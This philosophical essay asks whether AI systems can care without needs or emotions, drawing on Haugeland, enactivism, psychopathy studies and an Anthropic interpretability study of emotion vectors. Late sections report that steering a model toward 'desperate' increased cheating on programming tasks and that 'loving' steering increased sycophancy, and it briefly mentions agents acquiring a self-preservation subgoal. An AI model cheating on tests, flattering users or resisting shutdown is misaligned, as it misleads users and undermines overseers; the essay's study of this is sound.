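A midwife who has never given birth knows which pains are normal and which are a sign of danger. She knows what usually helps, and when to stop talking. In most respects she knows far more about childbirth than a mother of two, but the mother knows what a contraction is like. If a woman in labour shouts that the midwife has no idea how much it hurts, the woman is right. Not knowing might even make the midwife too slow to offer pain relief, but she could avoid that mistake by believing her patients.

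So someone can give good care without having had the particular experience. This doesn't tell us much about machines, because the midwife has been in pain, frightened and exhausted, and the counsellor has presumably missed someone, even if nobody close to them has died. They can use these experiences, as Kind describes, to imagine the ones they haven't had. To find out how much these other experiences matter, we would need to see how well someone could do the job without them. People with impaired emotion come somewhat closer to that, but every midwife has felt something.

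Those other experiences are probably most useful for noticing what people don't say. If a woman in labour goes silent and keeps looking at the door, the midwife may recognise the fear because she has hidden her own in the same way. A language model can make the same inference if enough people have written about such silences, and people have written about many of them. It is more likely to miss things that people are too ashamed to write about or find too obvious to mention, such as being able to see popcorn through a transparent bag.

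People's own experience can also mislead them about what others feel. Suppose Ruth nursed her husband through a long illness and was partly relieved when he died. A counsellor who was devastated by her own husband's death might say that she knows exactly how Ruth feels, and never hear about the relief. This counsellor has the same problem as Marianna, who has seen all the colours but can't tell which one other people are seeing. A counsellor who had never lost anyone might be more likely to ask Ruth how she feels.

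People also want more from a helper than knowledge. Anat Perry, a psychologist who studies empathy, says on Harvard Thinking that AI "doesn't know what it is to suffer". Her research suggests a second reason why people prefer human empathy. People valued identical replies more when they thought a human had written them, so the preference can't have come from greater insight in the replies. Perry thinks people value human empathy because it takes some of a person's limited time and effort, which suggests that the person might be there next time too. A woman in labour may be grateful to the midwife for staying past the end of her shift, whether or not the midwife has children.

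The system's lack of experience would matter most when Ruth doesn't say what she wants. Suppose the care agency can send a different stranger to bathe her every morning, or the same woman twice a week. If Ruth says she would rather be a bit grubby than undress for strangers, the system can book the right option even though it has never been embarrassed. But she might be too embarrassed to say so, and tell each stranger that she has already washed. Her daughter, who has told similar lies out of embarrassment, would probably guess why. The system would have to infer it from motion readings that show nobody went into the bathroom, and from what other people have written about shame.

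## Whether anything can matter to a machine that has goals but no needs

A system that has read enough about shame might work out why Ruth keeps telling the carers that she has already washed. The philosopher John Haugeland would have said that it still didn't understand her, because nothing can embarrass a computer. In his 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language", he wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, a machine can pursue a goal even though nothing matters to it.

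### Haugeland and the pet rat

Haugeland argued from stories. *The Prospects for AI*, Lancaster University's course notes on the essay, repeats one about a friend of his whose pet white rat followed her around campus. One day a dog frightened the rat, and it ran so far up her trouser leg that any movement might have crushed it. She sheepishly lowered her jeans, pulled the rat out and got a round of applause.

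German has several words for "sheepish", depending on whether it means simple, stupid or bashful. Haugeland claimed that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating how embarrassing the incident being described was. He thought this required a sense of self that matters to the translator and that an awkward moment can damage.

Haugeland made the same point with one of Aesop's fables. A snake kills a farmer's son, and the farmer cuts off its tail. After more revenge by the snake, the farmer suggests that they are even and should be friends. The snake refuses because the farmer can never forget the death of his son, and the snake can never forget the loss of its tail. Haugeland thought readers had to be personally involved to understand such stories, and that everyday conversation is full of similar cases. He concluded that only a being that cares about who it is can read at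 all. But he wrote that machines lack a personality "at present", so he didn't rule out a machine that had one.

The translation test no longer helps his case much. In *Haugeland's understanding*, Lemelin (2025) accepts that language models now appear to have the lesser abilities that Haugeland thought a reader needs, such as common sense. Given the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", for example, ChatGPT correctly said that the raincoat was wet. A current model would very probably also pick the right German word for "sheepish". If it can do that without ever having been embarrassed, choosing the right word doesn't require the experience of embarrassment.

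Lemelin defends Haugeland in a different way, drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Lemelin thinks caring changes the ability to process language itself, so a machine that produces the same sentences as a human isn't doing the same thing. People tend to assume instead that humans and machines share this ability, and that humans have a self in addition. A biologist who cares about her subject checks her results carefully, but she is also prepared to give up the whole framework she works in if it fails, even though she would lose much of her sense of who she is. According to Lemelin, a language model has nothing to lose in this way, so it doesn't understand what it writes.

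Lemelin's version preserves Haugeland's conclusion but makes it much harder to test. Haugeland had named a task that a machine without a self ought to fail, whereas on Lemelin's version a machine could succeed at every task and still understand nothing. Lemelin's standard may also be too high for people. Ruth's five-year-old great-grandson can follow the fable about the snake, and might cry over it, though he has never questioned a framework. Lemelin could answer that the boy has the capacity to do so and will grow into it, but the boy already understands the fable.

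Haugeland still seems right that a language model is indifferent to how things turn out. If Ruth's system misjudges her, she has a bad month and nothing happens to the system. Some philosophers think they can explain this difference by looking at creatures much simpler than Ruth.

### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

Enactivists hold that minds develop out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. The philosopher Hans Jonas, who inspired many of them, pointed out in the 1960s that an organism, unlike a stone that lasts if nobody disturbs it, has to keep taking in and using up material to go on existing. He concluded that even the simplest organism has a kind of concern for itself.

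Evan Thompson and Ezequiel Di Paolo developed this into a theory of where value comes from. A living cell continually makes its own parts, which biologists call autopoiesis, or self-production. The process is precarious, meaning it stops permanently if conditions get bad enough. So some conditions are good for the cell and others are bad for it, regardless of what anyone else thinks. Bacteria swim towards sugar because it is food for them, and it is food only because of how they live. Di Paolo added that self-production alone isn't enough to make conditions good or bad for an organism, since it either continues or stops. The organism must also be able to detect worsening conditions and respond before it dies, an ability he called adaptivity.

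In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) applies a similar account to language models. Evolution has given animals internal stand-ins for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because of the taste, before any poison can kill it. Heylighen thinks human values developed from many layers of such mechanisms. A language model has no equivalent, because it does nothing to maintain itself. If the power fails, it stops, and data centre staff have to fix the problem. He therefore says these systems have "acquired preferences" rather than "inherent values".

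*Transforming Agency* (2024) also concludes that a language model isn't a genuine autonomous agent. Its reason is that the model has no norms of its own. Taking orders wouldn't rule out autonomy, because the paper accepts that a being that creates its own norms can also adopt someone else's, as a nurse does when she follows a doctor's instructions. *Incorporating Machine-Others* (2026) adds that people still make sense of things in conversation with such a model, but that they have to do more of the interpreting. If so, when Ruth finds one of the system's remarks comforting, much of its meaning comes from her.

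Self-maintenance can't be the whole explanation, though. A candle flame also keeps itself going, by melting the wax it burns, but a draught doesn't matter to the flame. Di Paolo could say that the flame doesn't monitor its own condition. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* points out that flames appear spontaneously, whereas every organism comes from an earlier organism and has a history.

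Enactivism also explains self-concern much better than it explains love. Ruth's daughter loses sleep over her mother, which does nothing to keep the daughter alive. Ruth risks a fall on icy ground for the sake of some roses. They may need to be alive for anything to matter to them, but that doesn't explain why Ruth matters so much to her daughter, or the roses to Ruth.

### A goal and a need

A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. The philosopher Soran Reader defined a need as a requirement that, if unmet, puts a being's existence at risk and so damages the being.

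One way to tell a need from a goal is to remove the goal and see whether anything still goes wrong for the system. If Ruth is ill and loses her appetite, she no longer has the goal of eating, but she still needs food and will waste away without it. A chess program isn't worse off when it loses, and it wouldn't be worse off without the goal of checkmate either.

Ruth's system might acquire goals that look like needs. It can't look after her when it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on. Hinton expects clever agents to acquire the subgoal of staying alive in this way. But if the system could help her more by shutting down, perhaps to free the only power socket for her oxygen machine, its goal of looking after her would give it a reason to shut down. Heylighen doubts that AI systems will seek power or dominance, partly because nothing in their training resembles the competition that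 gave animals such drives. They might still be dangerous without those drives, because a system can pursue a subgoal stubbornly without needing anything.

### Danielsen and Roeser's argument

Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent to the assessment*, use needs to argue that machines can't reason according to human values. Their argument has roughly these steps:

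1. Core human values, including moral values and the values of close relationships, come from needs that people have because they have bodies.
2. Emotions respond to those values. They show a person what matters to her and how it is faring.
3. AI systems have no bodies and no needs of this kind.
4. Acquiring human values and emotions requires needs similar to human ones.
5. So AI systems can't genuinely reason according to those values.

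They make a partial exception for instrumental values, such as economic ones, which people might be able to delegate to a machine.

Danielsen and Roeser combine Reader's view that our most basic needs are the foundation of important values with Martha Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgements about things that are important to our flourishing but outside our control. Grief, for example, is a response to the value of having people close to you. On this combined account, people need attachments to others, so they value trust, and so dealing with someone trustworthy feels different from dealing with someone who isn't. Nussbaum objects to basing public policy on a list of universal needs, but Danielsen and Roeser think her account of emotion is compatible with theirs because she says that in having emotions we acknowledge that we are needy and incomplete.

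An obvious objection is that an AI system "needs" data. Danielsen and Roeser reply that a car needs fuel in the same sense, and that the car's need really reflects people's need to get around. They also discuss the suggestion that advanced systems might seek money or power as subgoals. They concede that such subgoals would do for the system what needs do for people, but they think any values that grew out of them would be neither human nor moral.

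### Testing the premises

The claim that values come from needs is plausible for trust, comfort and company. It is less obvious for Ruth's garden, since she could live without it. Danielsen and Roeser could reply that she would be damaged or incomplete without it, and they may well be right. But if anything whose loss would leave her incomplete counts as a need, then "needs" starts to mean "whatever matters to her", and needs no longer explain why things matter. Still, Danielsen and Roeser claim only that needs are the source of an important part of human values, which is hard to deny.

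Emotions may not reliably identify those values. Danielsen and Roeser accept that emotions can be biased or even racist and that people have to reflect on them critically, so people can't determine what is valuable from an emotion alone.

Current language models have no needs, but somebody might build a machine that has to maintain itself. A care robot for Ruth, for example, might return to its charger whenever its battery runs low. Charging itself would only be another goal. If someone deleted the charging routine, the robot would run out of power and sit in the hallway, undamaged, until someone plugged it in. Heylighen also thinks that a robot body isn't enough, because it consists mostly of hard, inert material and lacks an organism's sensitivity to its own condition.

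A machine with a more radical design could in principle have needs. Suppose a robot's parts wore out within days, it had to find materials and rebuild itself, and nobody could restart it once it had stopped. It would then need those materials in much the way a plant needs water. It wouldn't matter that someone had designed it that way, because people didn't choose to need food either. Heylighen allows that something non-biological might one day have experiences, though he says nobody is ready to build a system as complex and sensitive as an organism.

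That still wouldn't settle whether anything mattered to the robot. Plants have needs, but most people doubt that anything matters to them in the sense Haugeland meant, and Scheffler's conditions for valuing also include emotions. The robot's needs also wouldn't be much like Ruth's. It would need metal and electricity, but not company or privacy in the bath. Its needs might even make it a worse carer, because it would have to choose between making her breakfast and repairing itself.

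The argument is weakest where it moves from the origin of values to what it takes to reason with them. Even if every human value began in a bodily need, someone without that need could still learn what the value requires. A vet can tell when a lizard is too cold and needs to bask, though the vet's own body keeps itself warm. But the vet has many other needs, so this example, like that of the midwife who has never given birth, shows only that a carer needn't share the particular need.

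Heylighen, who agrees with Danielsen and Roeser that machines lack inherent values, thinks language models learn human values from what people have written. If a model completes "Killing innocent people is", the likely continuations are all condemnations. He concludes that models give ethical answers by default. That is too optimistic, since people have also written many cruel things and plans for crimes, and models learn from those too. His basic point still holds, because a model can learn what people value without having the needs that made those things valuable.

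The strength of Danielsen and Roeser's conclusion depends largely on what "genuinely" means. If genuine reasoning means reaching the right judgement for the right reasons, their argument doesn't rule it out for machines. If it means reasoning as someone for whom the outcome matters, their argument is much stronger, but a machine could fail their test and still give excellent advice.

### Nussbaum's immortals

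Danielsen and Roeser also rely on Nussbaum's thought experiment about beings that can't die. Nussbaum argues that an immortal can't be courageous, because courage is partly a way of facing death, and can't love anyone in the way that includes being willing to die for them. She adds that this part of love must be "completely mysterious and obscure" to people with no sense of mortality.

The first two claims seem right, but they are about having a virtue, and the last is about understanding one. An immortal historian could learn to tell courage from recklessness by studying which soldiers ran and which stayed, though the historian would have to learn this from mortals, as language models have.

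Immortals might still forget to consider how little time a person may have left. Suppose Ruth, who is 84 and has a bad hip, wants to plant a new rose this spring. An immortal would lose nothing by waiting a year, so "do it next spring" would seem like sensible advice, but Ruth can't assume she has many springs left. An immortal could easily work this out, but it would have to remember that it mattered, whereas her neighbour, who is 79, is unlikely to forget.

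### The Dutch benefits scandal

Danielsen and Roeser's main practical example is a Dutch scandal that began around 2005. By their account, the tax authorities used an automated system, based on correlations in past data, to look for people wrongly claiming benefits. The system singled out families with dual nationality and non-Western immigrant backgrounds for extra scrutiny. Families that had made even a tiny mistake were blacklisted and had to repay enormous sums that bore no relation to the mistake.

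Nobody in government responded to the families' complaints. Many families were ruined financially, marriages broke up, and the authorities took many children away from their parents. The government took years to admit there was a problem. A parliamentary committee called its report "Unprecedented Injustice", and the government fell in 2021. Many families were still waiting for their promised compensation in 2025.

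Danielsen and Roeser think a compassionate, humane perspective could have alerted people to the injustice. That is surely true, but it isn't clear that the machine was where compassion was missing. People built the racist assumptions into the system, and people chose to treat families as guilty until they proved otherwise. A clerk applying the same rules by hand would have ruined the same families, though more slowly. The officials who didn't answer had bodies, needs and emotions, and presumably many had children, but that clearly wasn't enough to make them respond to other people's needs.

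Danielsen and Roeser accept much of this. They call the racist assumptions "moral garbage" and say the developers should have used better values. But if developers can build better values into a system, then its lack of needs didn't cause this failure. The software was also very unlike a modern language model, so we can't infer much from its failure about what such a model could understand.

The example is better evidence about what happens when institutions automate decisions. A clerk sending the hundredth ruinous letter might hesitate, ask a colleague whether this can be right, or refuse. Danielsen and Roeser say institutions still depend on the integrity and courage of such employees. Software can send thousands of letters without anyone having to read one, so there are far fewer chances for someone to be moved. That is a good reason to keep people responsible for such decisions, even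 if machines one day understand compassion very well.

The same thing could happen to Ruth on a small scale. She has told three strangers that she has already washed, and each has recorded that she declined help. The agency's software might cancel her visits after the third refusal, because someone at the agency set that rule to save money. A system with no needs could be programmed to ask why she keeps refusing, and a human manager could ask her too if the agency gave him time to look at the record.

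## What emotions do in moral judgement, in people and in language models

A manager who looked at Ruth's record might feel ashamed that his agency had driven an old woman to lie about her baths. He may realise that the agency did wrong through feeling ashamed, or he may realise it first and feel ashamed afterwards. If people need emotion to tell right from wrong, a machine without feelings can at best copy their moral judgements. Psychologists have tested whether people do need it by studying those whose emotions are impaired. More recently, researchers at the AI company Anthropic have looked inside a language model for something that works like emotion.

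### Feelings as part of a moral concept

Sentimentalism is the view that moral judgement depends on emotion. The philosopher Jesse Prinz defends a strong version in *The Emotional Construction of Morals* (2007), arguing that moral concepts are partly made of emotional dispositions. On his view, thinking that cruelty is wrong means being disposed to feel anger or disgust at other people's cruelty and guilt at one's own. A person can judge that torture is wrong without feeling anything at the time, as long as witnessing torture would upset them.

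Supporters of this view often cite experiments in which a passing emotion changes a moral judgement. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a neutral word, who then condemned characters more harshly in stories that contained it. But when Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled such studies in 2015, they found that disgust had only a small effect on moral judgement, and possibly none once they allowed for unpublished results. Even a large effect wouldn't prove Prinz right, because a feeling can influence a judgement without being part of what the judgement is about, as when a teacher in a bad mood marks essays harshly.

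People with impaired emotions provide a better test. If Prinz is right, someone who never had the necessary emotional dispositions would lack moral concepts, although they could learn to use moral words as other people do. Prinz thinks psychopaths are roughly in this position.

### Psychopaths and the rules of the classroom

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by shallow emotions, a lack of guilt and empathy, and persistent antisocial behaviour. Clinicians usually assess it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which they score from an interview and the person's criminal and medical records.

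In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave psychopaths a test that developmental psychologists had designed for children. It contrasts moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, with conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. Most people, including young children, say talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting another child would still be wrong. Blair thought people learn this distinction through their distress at seeing others suffer, so he expected psychopaths not to make it.

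Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as psychiatric hospital patients whom the law classed as having "Psychopathic Disorder". The psychopaths treated conventional rules as moral ones, and said that talking in class would be wrong even with the teacher's permission. One would expect someone without empathy to make the opposite mistake, treating hitting as no worse than talking and accepting both if the teacher did. The psychopaths also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other offenders did when they explained why an act was wrong.

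Blair suggested that the patients wanted to convince people they had learned the rules. That is quite likely, since patients in a secure hospital have good reason to look reformed. But if so, their answers don't show whether they could tell the rules apart.

To discourage prisoners from trying to impress anyone by condemning everything, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 of them a version of the test in which exactly half the acts broke moral rules, and told them so. Total psychopathy scores didn't predict how well the prisoners sorted the acts, and the researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

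In *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that the new version also made the task easier, because knowing how many acts belong in each group is a useful hint. He also reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, which doesn't surprise him because intelligent people can pick up the patterns in how others use words. Total psychopathy scores made no difference, but prisoners who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist did worse. Levy suggests that these prisoners used their intelligence as far as it would take them, then had to rely on their own poor judgement.

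This is a human version of the facsimile problem. A language model has had even more training in picking up such patterns, so it too might classify familiar acts well but new ones badly.

### "Would you?"

Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave harder cases to 14 psychopaths and 23 other offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital, and to 35 healthy men. In a standard stress test, the stress hormone cortisol rose in the other two groups but not significantly in the psychopaths, which is some evidence that their emotional responses were flat.

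The men read 21 dilemmas in which harming someone would do some good. In seven the harm was impersonal, such as flipping a switch so that a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the other 14 it was personal, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. People usually find personal harm harder to accept, and many psychologists think this is because it provokes a stronger emotion. If so, psychopaths should be less bothered than other people by pushing the man.

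All three groups accepted the impersonal harms more often than the personal ones, with no significant difference between the groups. The psychopaths also scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire about, for example, how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand the difference between right and wrong but don't care about it.

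A sample of 14 psychopaths is small for that conclusion. On 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas in which the harm would benefit others, the psychopaths accepted the harm more often than the comparison groups did, and on four of those by 20 to 40 percentage points. The differences weren't statistically significant because answers varied so much within each group, but with so few psychopaths the study could easily have missed a real difference. It also asked participants "Would you" do it, which is an awkward way to test moral knowledge, because someone might do a thing they think is wrong or refuse to do a thing they think is right.

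Later work suggests that this distinction matters. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found what its title states. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites other studies that linked psychopathy to choosing to sacrifice one person for several, but not to judging that this is right. These results broadly support Cima and colleagues' conclusion, although they also suggest that the question Cima and colleagues asked should have revealed a difference.

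The dilemmas may also be the wrong test. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas are about abstract principles, which people can work out without emotion, but that psychopathy does affect judgements about causing other people distress. Judgements about causing distress are closer to the ones a carer has to make. Ruth's system, for example, might have to decide whether to frighten her about falling so that she stays indoors.

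Psychopathic traits also appear to weaken people's response to moral rules. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies that separate three influences on a person's answers: the consequences of an act, the moral norms it would break, and a general preference for doing nothing. A simple choice between one death and five does not separate them. Across several samples, people with stronger psychopathic traits were consistently less sensitive to norms, but findings on sensitivity to consequences were mixed. Most participants were ordinary volunteers recruited online, so the results may not hold for psychopathic offenders.

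Psychopaths seem able to say which familiar acts are wrong, but it is less clear that they judge subtler harms as well as other people do. Prinz can accept that they use moral words correctly and still deny that they have moral concepts. He then needs some other sign that they lack these concepts, and their judgements of harms that depend on somebody's feelings seem the most promising place to look.

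### Patients who lost their emotions as adults

Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, often dulls people's emotions but leaves their intelligence normal. The best-known case is a man called EVR, who lost much of this region at 35 when surgeons removed a tumour. He had been a successful accountant, but after the operation he lost his savings in a reckless business venture, divorced twice, and could spend hours choosing a restaurant.

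Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio tested EVR's social knowledge in 1991. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of various actions, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did at least as well as healthy people. Damasio later wrote that EVR, after listing many sensible options, remarked that he still wouldn't know what to do.

So EVR kept his knowledge of right and wrong when his emotions faded, at least when he answered questions on paper. In 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues compared six patients with damage to the same brain region, 12 patients with brain damage elsewhere, and 12 healthy people. The six judged most cases normally. But in personal dilemmas, they were much more likely than the others to say that one should do something horrible to save several lives, such as smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find and kill everyone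 in hiding.

A sentimentalist would say that the patients lacked the horror that stops other people, so they counted the lives. Cima and colleagues, who used the same dilemmas, suggest that a process other than emotion might decide that an act is wrong, while emotion affects how wrong it seems. The patients would then still have judged smothering the baby to be bad, but less bad than other people did. The results fit both explanations.

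Philosophers also disagree about what EVR and similar patients show. Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that they make genuine moral judgements without being motivated by them. She noted that they use moral words correctly and reason well, but often behave badly and lack the usual sweat response to disturbing pictures. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that nobody had shown this, because the tests asked what an imaginary person ought to do. Nobody had recorded a patient who sincerely thought "I ought to do this now" but felt no motivation to do it. Kennett and Fine also pointed out that the patients' troubles mostly come from bad decisions about their own lives, which aren't necessarily moral failures.

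Kennett and Fine seem right about the gap in the evidence. Whether a moral judgement has to motivate the person who makes it is a separate dispute. Roskies's argument about sentimentalism depends only on her first claim, that the patients still make real moral judgements. The patients answer most questions normally, which is a good reason to accept that claim.

But these patients had already learned their values while their emotions were intact. EVR had 35 years of being scolded, feeling guilty and seeing people he had hurt, and he may have been drawing on what he learned then. These cases therefore don't show that someone could learn those values without emotions.

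In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two people whose prefrontal cortex had been damaged before they were 16 months old. As young adults they had normal intelligence, but they lied, stole and showed little remorse. Unlike EVR, they also reasoned about moral dilemmas at the level of much younger children. This suggests that people need working emotions to learn right from wrong, and need them less to recall it later. But the study described only two people, and damage at that age could also have disrupted other kinds of learning.

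A language model fits neither pattern, because it never learned by feeling guilty but did learn from text by people who had. Psychopaths and EVR are also poor stand-ins for a machine that feels nothing, since psychopaths get angry and bored, and EVR could still feel pain.

### Sutskever's value function

EVR's trouble with restaurants suggests that emotion also helps people decide. In November 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described a very similar man to Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The man felt no emotion after brain damage. He was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever thought the nearest thing to emotion in machine learning is "some kind of a value function thing".

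A value function is a running estimate of how well things are going. In reinforcement learning, a system often gets no reward until it has finished a task. If the task takes thousands of steps, the system learns nothing until the end, and then can't easily tell which steps were good. A value function V gives each situation s a number:

V(s) = the total reward the system can expect from s onwards

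Suppose a chess program gets 1 point for a win and 0 for a loss, and its value function rates its position at 0.6. It then loses a rook without getting anything in return, and the estimate drops to 0.2. The program can treat the drop of 0.4 as a sign that its last move was bad, without waiting for the end of the game.

If emotions do a similar job, EVR's indecision makes sense. Most people feel slightly put off by a restaurant that is nearly empty and stop considering it. Without that signal, he had to keep comparing menus and seating plans. A value function might also help Ruth's system. If the system had to wait until the end of the year to learn whether it had looked after her well, it could neglect her for months. An estimate that fell in the week she gave up gardening would prompt it to change something at once.

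Sutskever said that machine learning has no great analogy for emotion, and that a model may or may not learn something equivalent from predicting text. He also said that anything a system can do with a value function it can do without one, only more slowly. He thought human emotions are useful partly because they are simple, since a simple signal works in many situations. But he added that hunger now guides people badly because food is so plentiful.

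*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the story about the man with brain damage. Someone with no emotion could hardly get dressed, so he had probably kept some. The injury may also have damaged his thinking directly. EVR's good test results make direct damage less likely in his case, but they don't rule it out, because choosing between restaurants is a different task from listing the options. The post also objects to treating emotions as simple and thoughts as sophisticated, which it calls an old prejudice in artificial intelligence.

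A single number leaves out a lot. Fear and anger both mean that things are going badly, but a frightened person backs away and an angry one may attack. A value function also depends on what counts as a reward, which someone else has usually decided. If the chess program got a point for losing, its estimate would go up when it lost a rook. Prinz thinks emotions have a more basic role, which is to make things count as good or bad in the first place. Sutskever's comparison doesn't explain how a machine would do that.

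### How Anthropic found 171 emotion vectors

Language models often write as though they had emotions. They apologise, sound pleased to help and express concern. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic looked for what produces this behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that was one of the leading models at the time.

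They started with a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "desperate", "loving" and "ashamed". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. Each story had to convey a character's emotion through what the character did, said and thought, without using the word or any close synonym.

The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each token. They skipped the first 49 tokens of each story, because the emotion might not be clear yet, and averaged the rest. The vector for an emotion is the difference between two averages:

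vector for "sad" = average activity on the sad stories − average activity over all the emotions

The subtraction removes what the stories share simply because they are emotional stories. The researchers also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's activity. The further the activity points in that direction on new text, the more strongly the vector is active.

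In a large collection of documents that the model hadn't written, each vector was most active on passages about its emotion. The vectors were also active when a message only implied an emotion. When a user wrote that his dog had died that morning after fourteen years and he didn't know what to do with its things, the "sad" vector was active just before the model replied. The "afraid" vector was active when a user wrote about an intruder at the door and a dying phone.

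The model might still have been reacting to sad-sounding words, so the researchers also wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, the user feels great, has just taken some Tylenol (a painkiller that is dangerous in large doses), and wants help getting more. The message is harmless when the dose is 1,000 mg, but at 8,000 mg it describes a life-threatening overdose, and the vector for "terrified" became more active. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector reflected how dangerous the situation was, not just the user's mood.

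This is close to how alarm works in a good carer. If Ruth cheerfully said she felt so well that she had taken a week's tablets at once, her daughter would be frightened even though Ruth wasn't.

### Changing the model's preferences

A vector could track emotion without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between every possible pair of 64 activities, in both orders. They converted its choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. A higher score means that the model chose the activity more often. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

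The vectors predicted these scores fairly well. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" vector was more active as the model read about them (a correlation of 0.71), and lower when the "hostile" vector was more active (−0.74).

The researchers then altered the model's internal activations directly, which they call steering. For half of the activities, they added an emotion vector while the model was reading about them, and they left the other half alone. Adding "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had been choosing half the time against some rival would win about 77% of the time after that rise and about 15% after that fall. The researchers tried 35 vectors, and those that had best predicted the model's preferences generally also had the largest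 effects.

So adding the vectors can change the preferences the model states. It is harder to say how much the vectors normally affect those preferences, because the researchers added them at half the average strength of the model's total activity at that point, which is a large amount. Adding them may also have changed how the model interpreted the options. For example, a model might choose "blissfully formatting data into tables" more often without caring any more about tables.

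The vectors affected behaviour as well as stated preferences. In tests that put the model under pressure, pushing it towards "desperate" made serious misbehaviour much more common, including cheating on programming tasks that had no honest solution. Sometimes it cheated even though nothing it wrote sounded desperate. Pushing it towards "calm" made misbehaviour rarer. In one of these tests, pushing it towards either "happy" or "sad" also reduced misbehaviour, so the vectors don't act like a single running estimate of how well things are going, such as Sutskever's.

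### "Loving" and telling people what they want to hear

The "loving" vector seems closest to care. It became more active as the model began its reply, whatever the user seemed to feel, even after the user complained that the last answer was useless. Sofroniew and colleagues think this shows the model preparing a caring response.

The researchers also tested the model for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or please them at the expense of the truth, which can do users real harm. Across the tests, pushing the model towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more sycophantic, while pushing it away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. Normally, the model politely suggested coincidence and a way of checking. When pushed towards "loving", it told the user that the paintings were a gift and asked what they would love to paint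 next. Pushing it away from "loving" made it reject the belief more bluntly than usual.

A loving friend wouldn't necessarily encourage the painter, so it seems odd that a "loving" vector would. This may be because the researchers made the vector by averaging over stories in which the model had conveyed affection through gestures, tone of voice and thoughts. The words it makes more likely include "treasure" and a heart symbol. The vector probably represents the warmth of love much better than it represents concern for the other person's good, which Frankfurt thought essential. People can also show warmth without that concern, as when a doting grandfather lets a child eat sweets until she is sick.

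Sofroniew and colleagues suggest aiming for the emotional balance of a trusted adviser, who can disagree with someone warmly. Strengthening "loving" in a model would not be enough to achieve that balance. If a designer tried to make Ruth's system care about her more in this way, the system might congratulate her for giving up her heart tablets.

### Which functions of emotion a model has

Sofroniew and colleagues found what they call "functional emotions", patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotion and driven by an internal representation of it. They say repeatedly that this doesn't show the model feels anything, and that their work doesn't address whether it could. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. *How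 Emotions Affect LLMs*, by neuroscientists at Stanford's Luo Lab, calls it debatable whether emotional computations in a language model can teach us about those in brains.

The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross go further and argue that language models lack core functions of emotion. But Sonnet 4.5 does appear to have some of the functions that emotions have in people. In a well-known model by Gross, an emotion begins when someone attends to a situation and judges that it matters to their goals. The emotion then changes what they feel, how their body responds and what they do.

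The vectors work best for judging a situation. The Tylenol experiment is good evidence that they track how serious it is, even when nobody in the conversation sounds worried. The steering experiments show that the vectors also influence what the model does, though the usual size of this effect is uncertain.

Someone who gets terrible news in the morning is still upset at lunch, which may affect their appetite and how readily they forgive people. The emotion vectors in Sonnet 4.5 are much worse at sustaining an emotion, because they mostly track whichever one is relevant to the next few words. When the model writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's at the end. The same vectors also represent the emotions of the user and anyone else in the text, so a highly active "sad" vector doesn't mean that the model itself is sad in any sense.

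The researchers looked for a lasting state by training another probe on conversations in which a speaker's emotion was hidden or irrelevant to the topic. The probe identified the right emotion out of 15 between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of conversation, compared with 7% for guessing. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with hardly any emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training examples. The model can still recompute the relevant emotion from earlier parts of a conversation, much as it seems to recompute its goal from the wording of a task. Helm's account of caring requires fear for the roses on a frosty night to lead to relief in the morning. A model could produce that sequence, but only if the text it was reading still included the frosty night.

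Language models have no bodily changes at all. Prinz also holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body, so on his view a language model has no emotions, and therefore has no moral concepts either and only borrows ours. A sentimentalist with a less bodily theory of emotion could more readily grant that a model has both.

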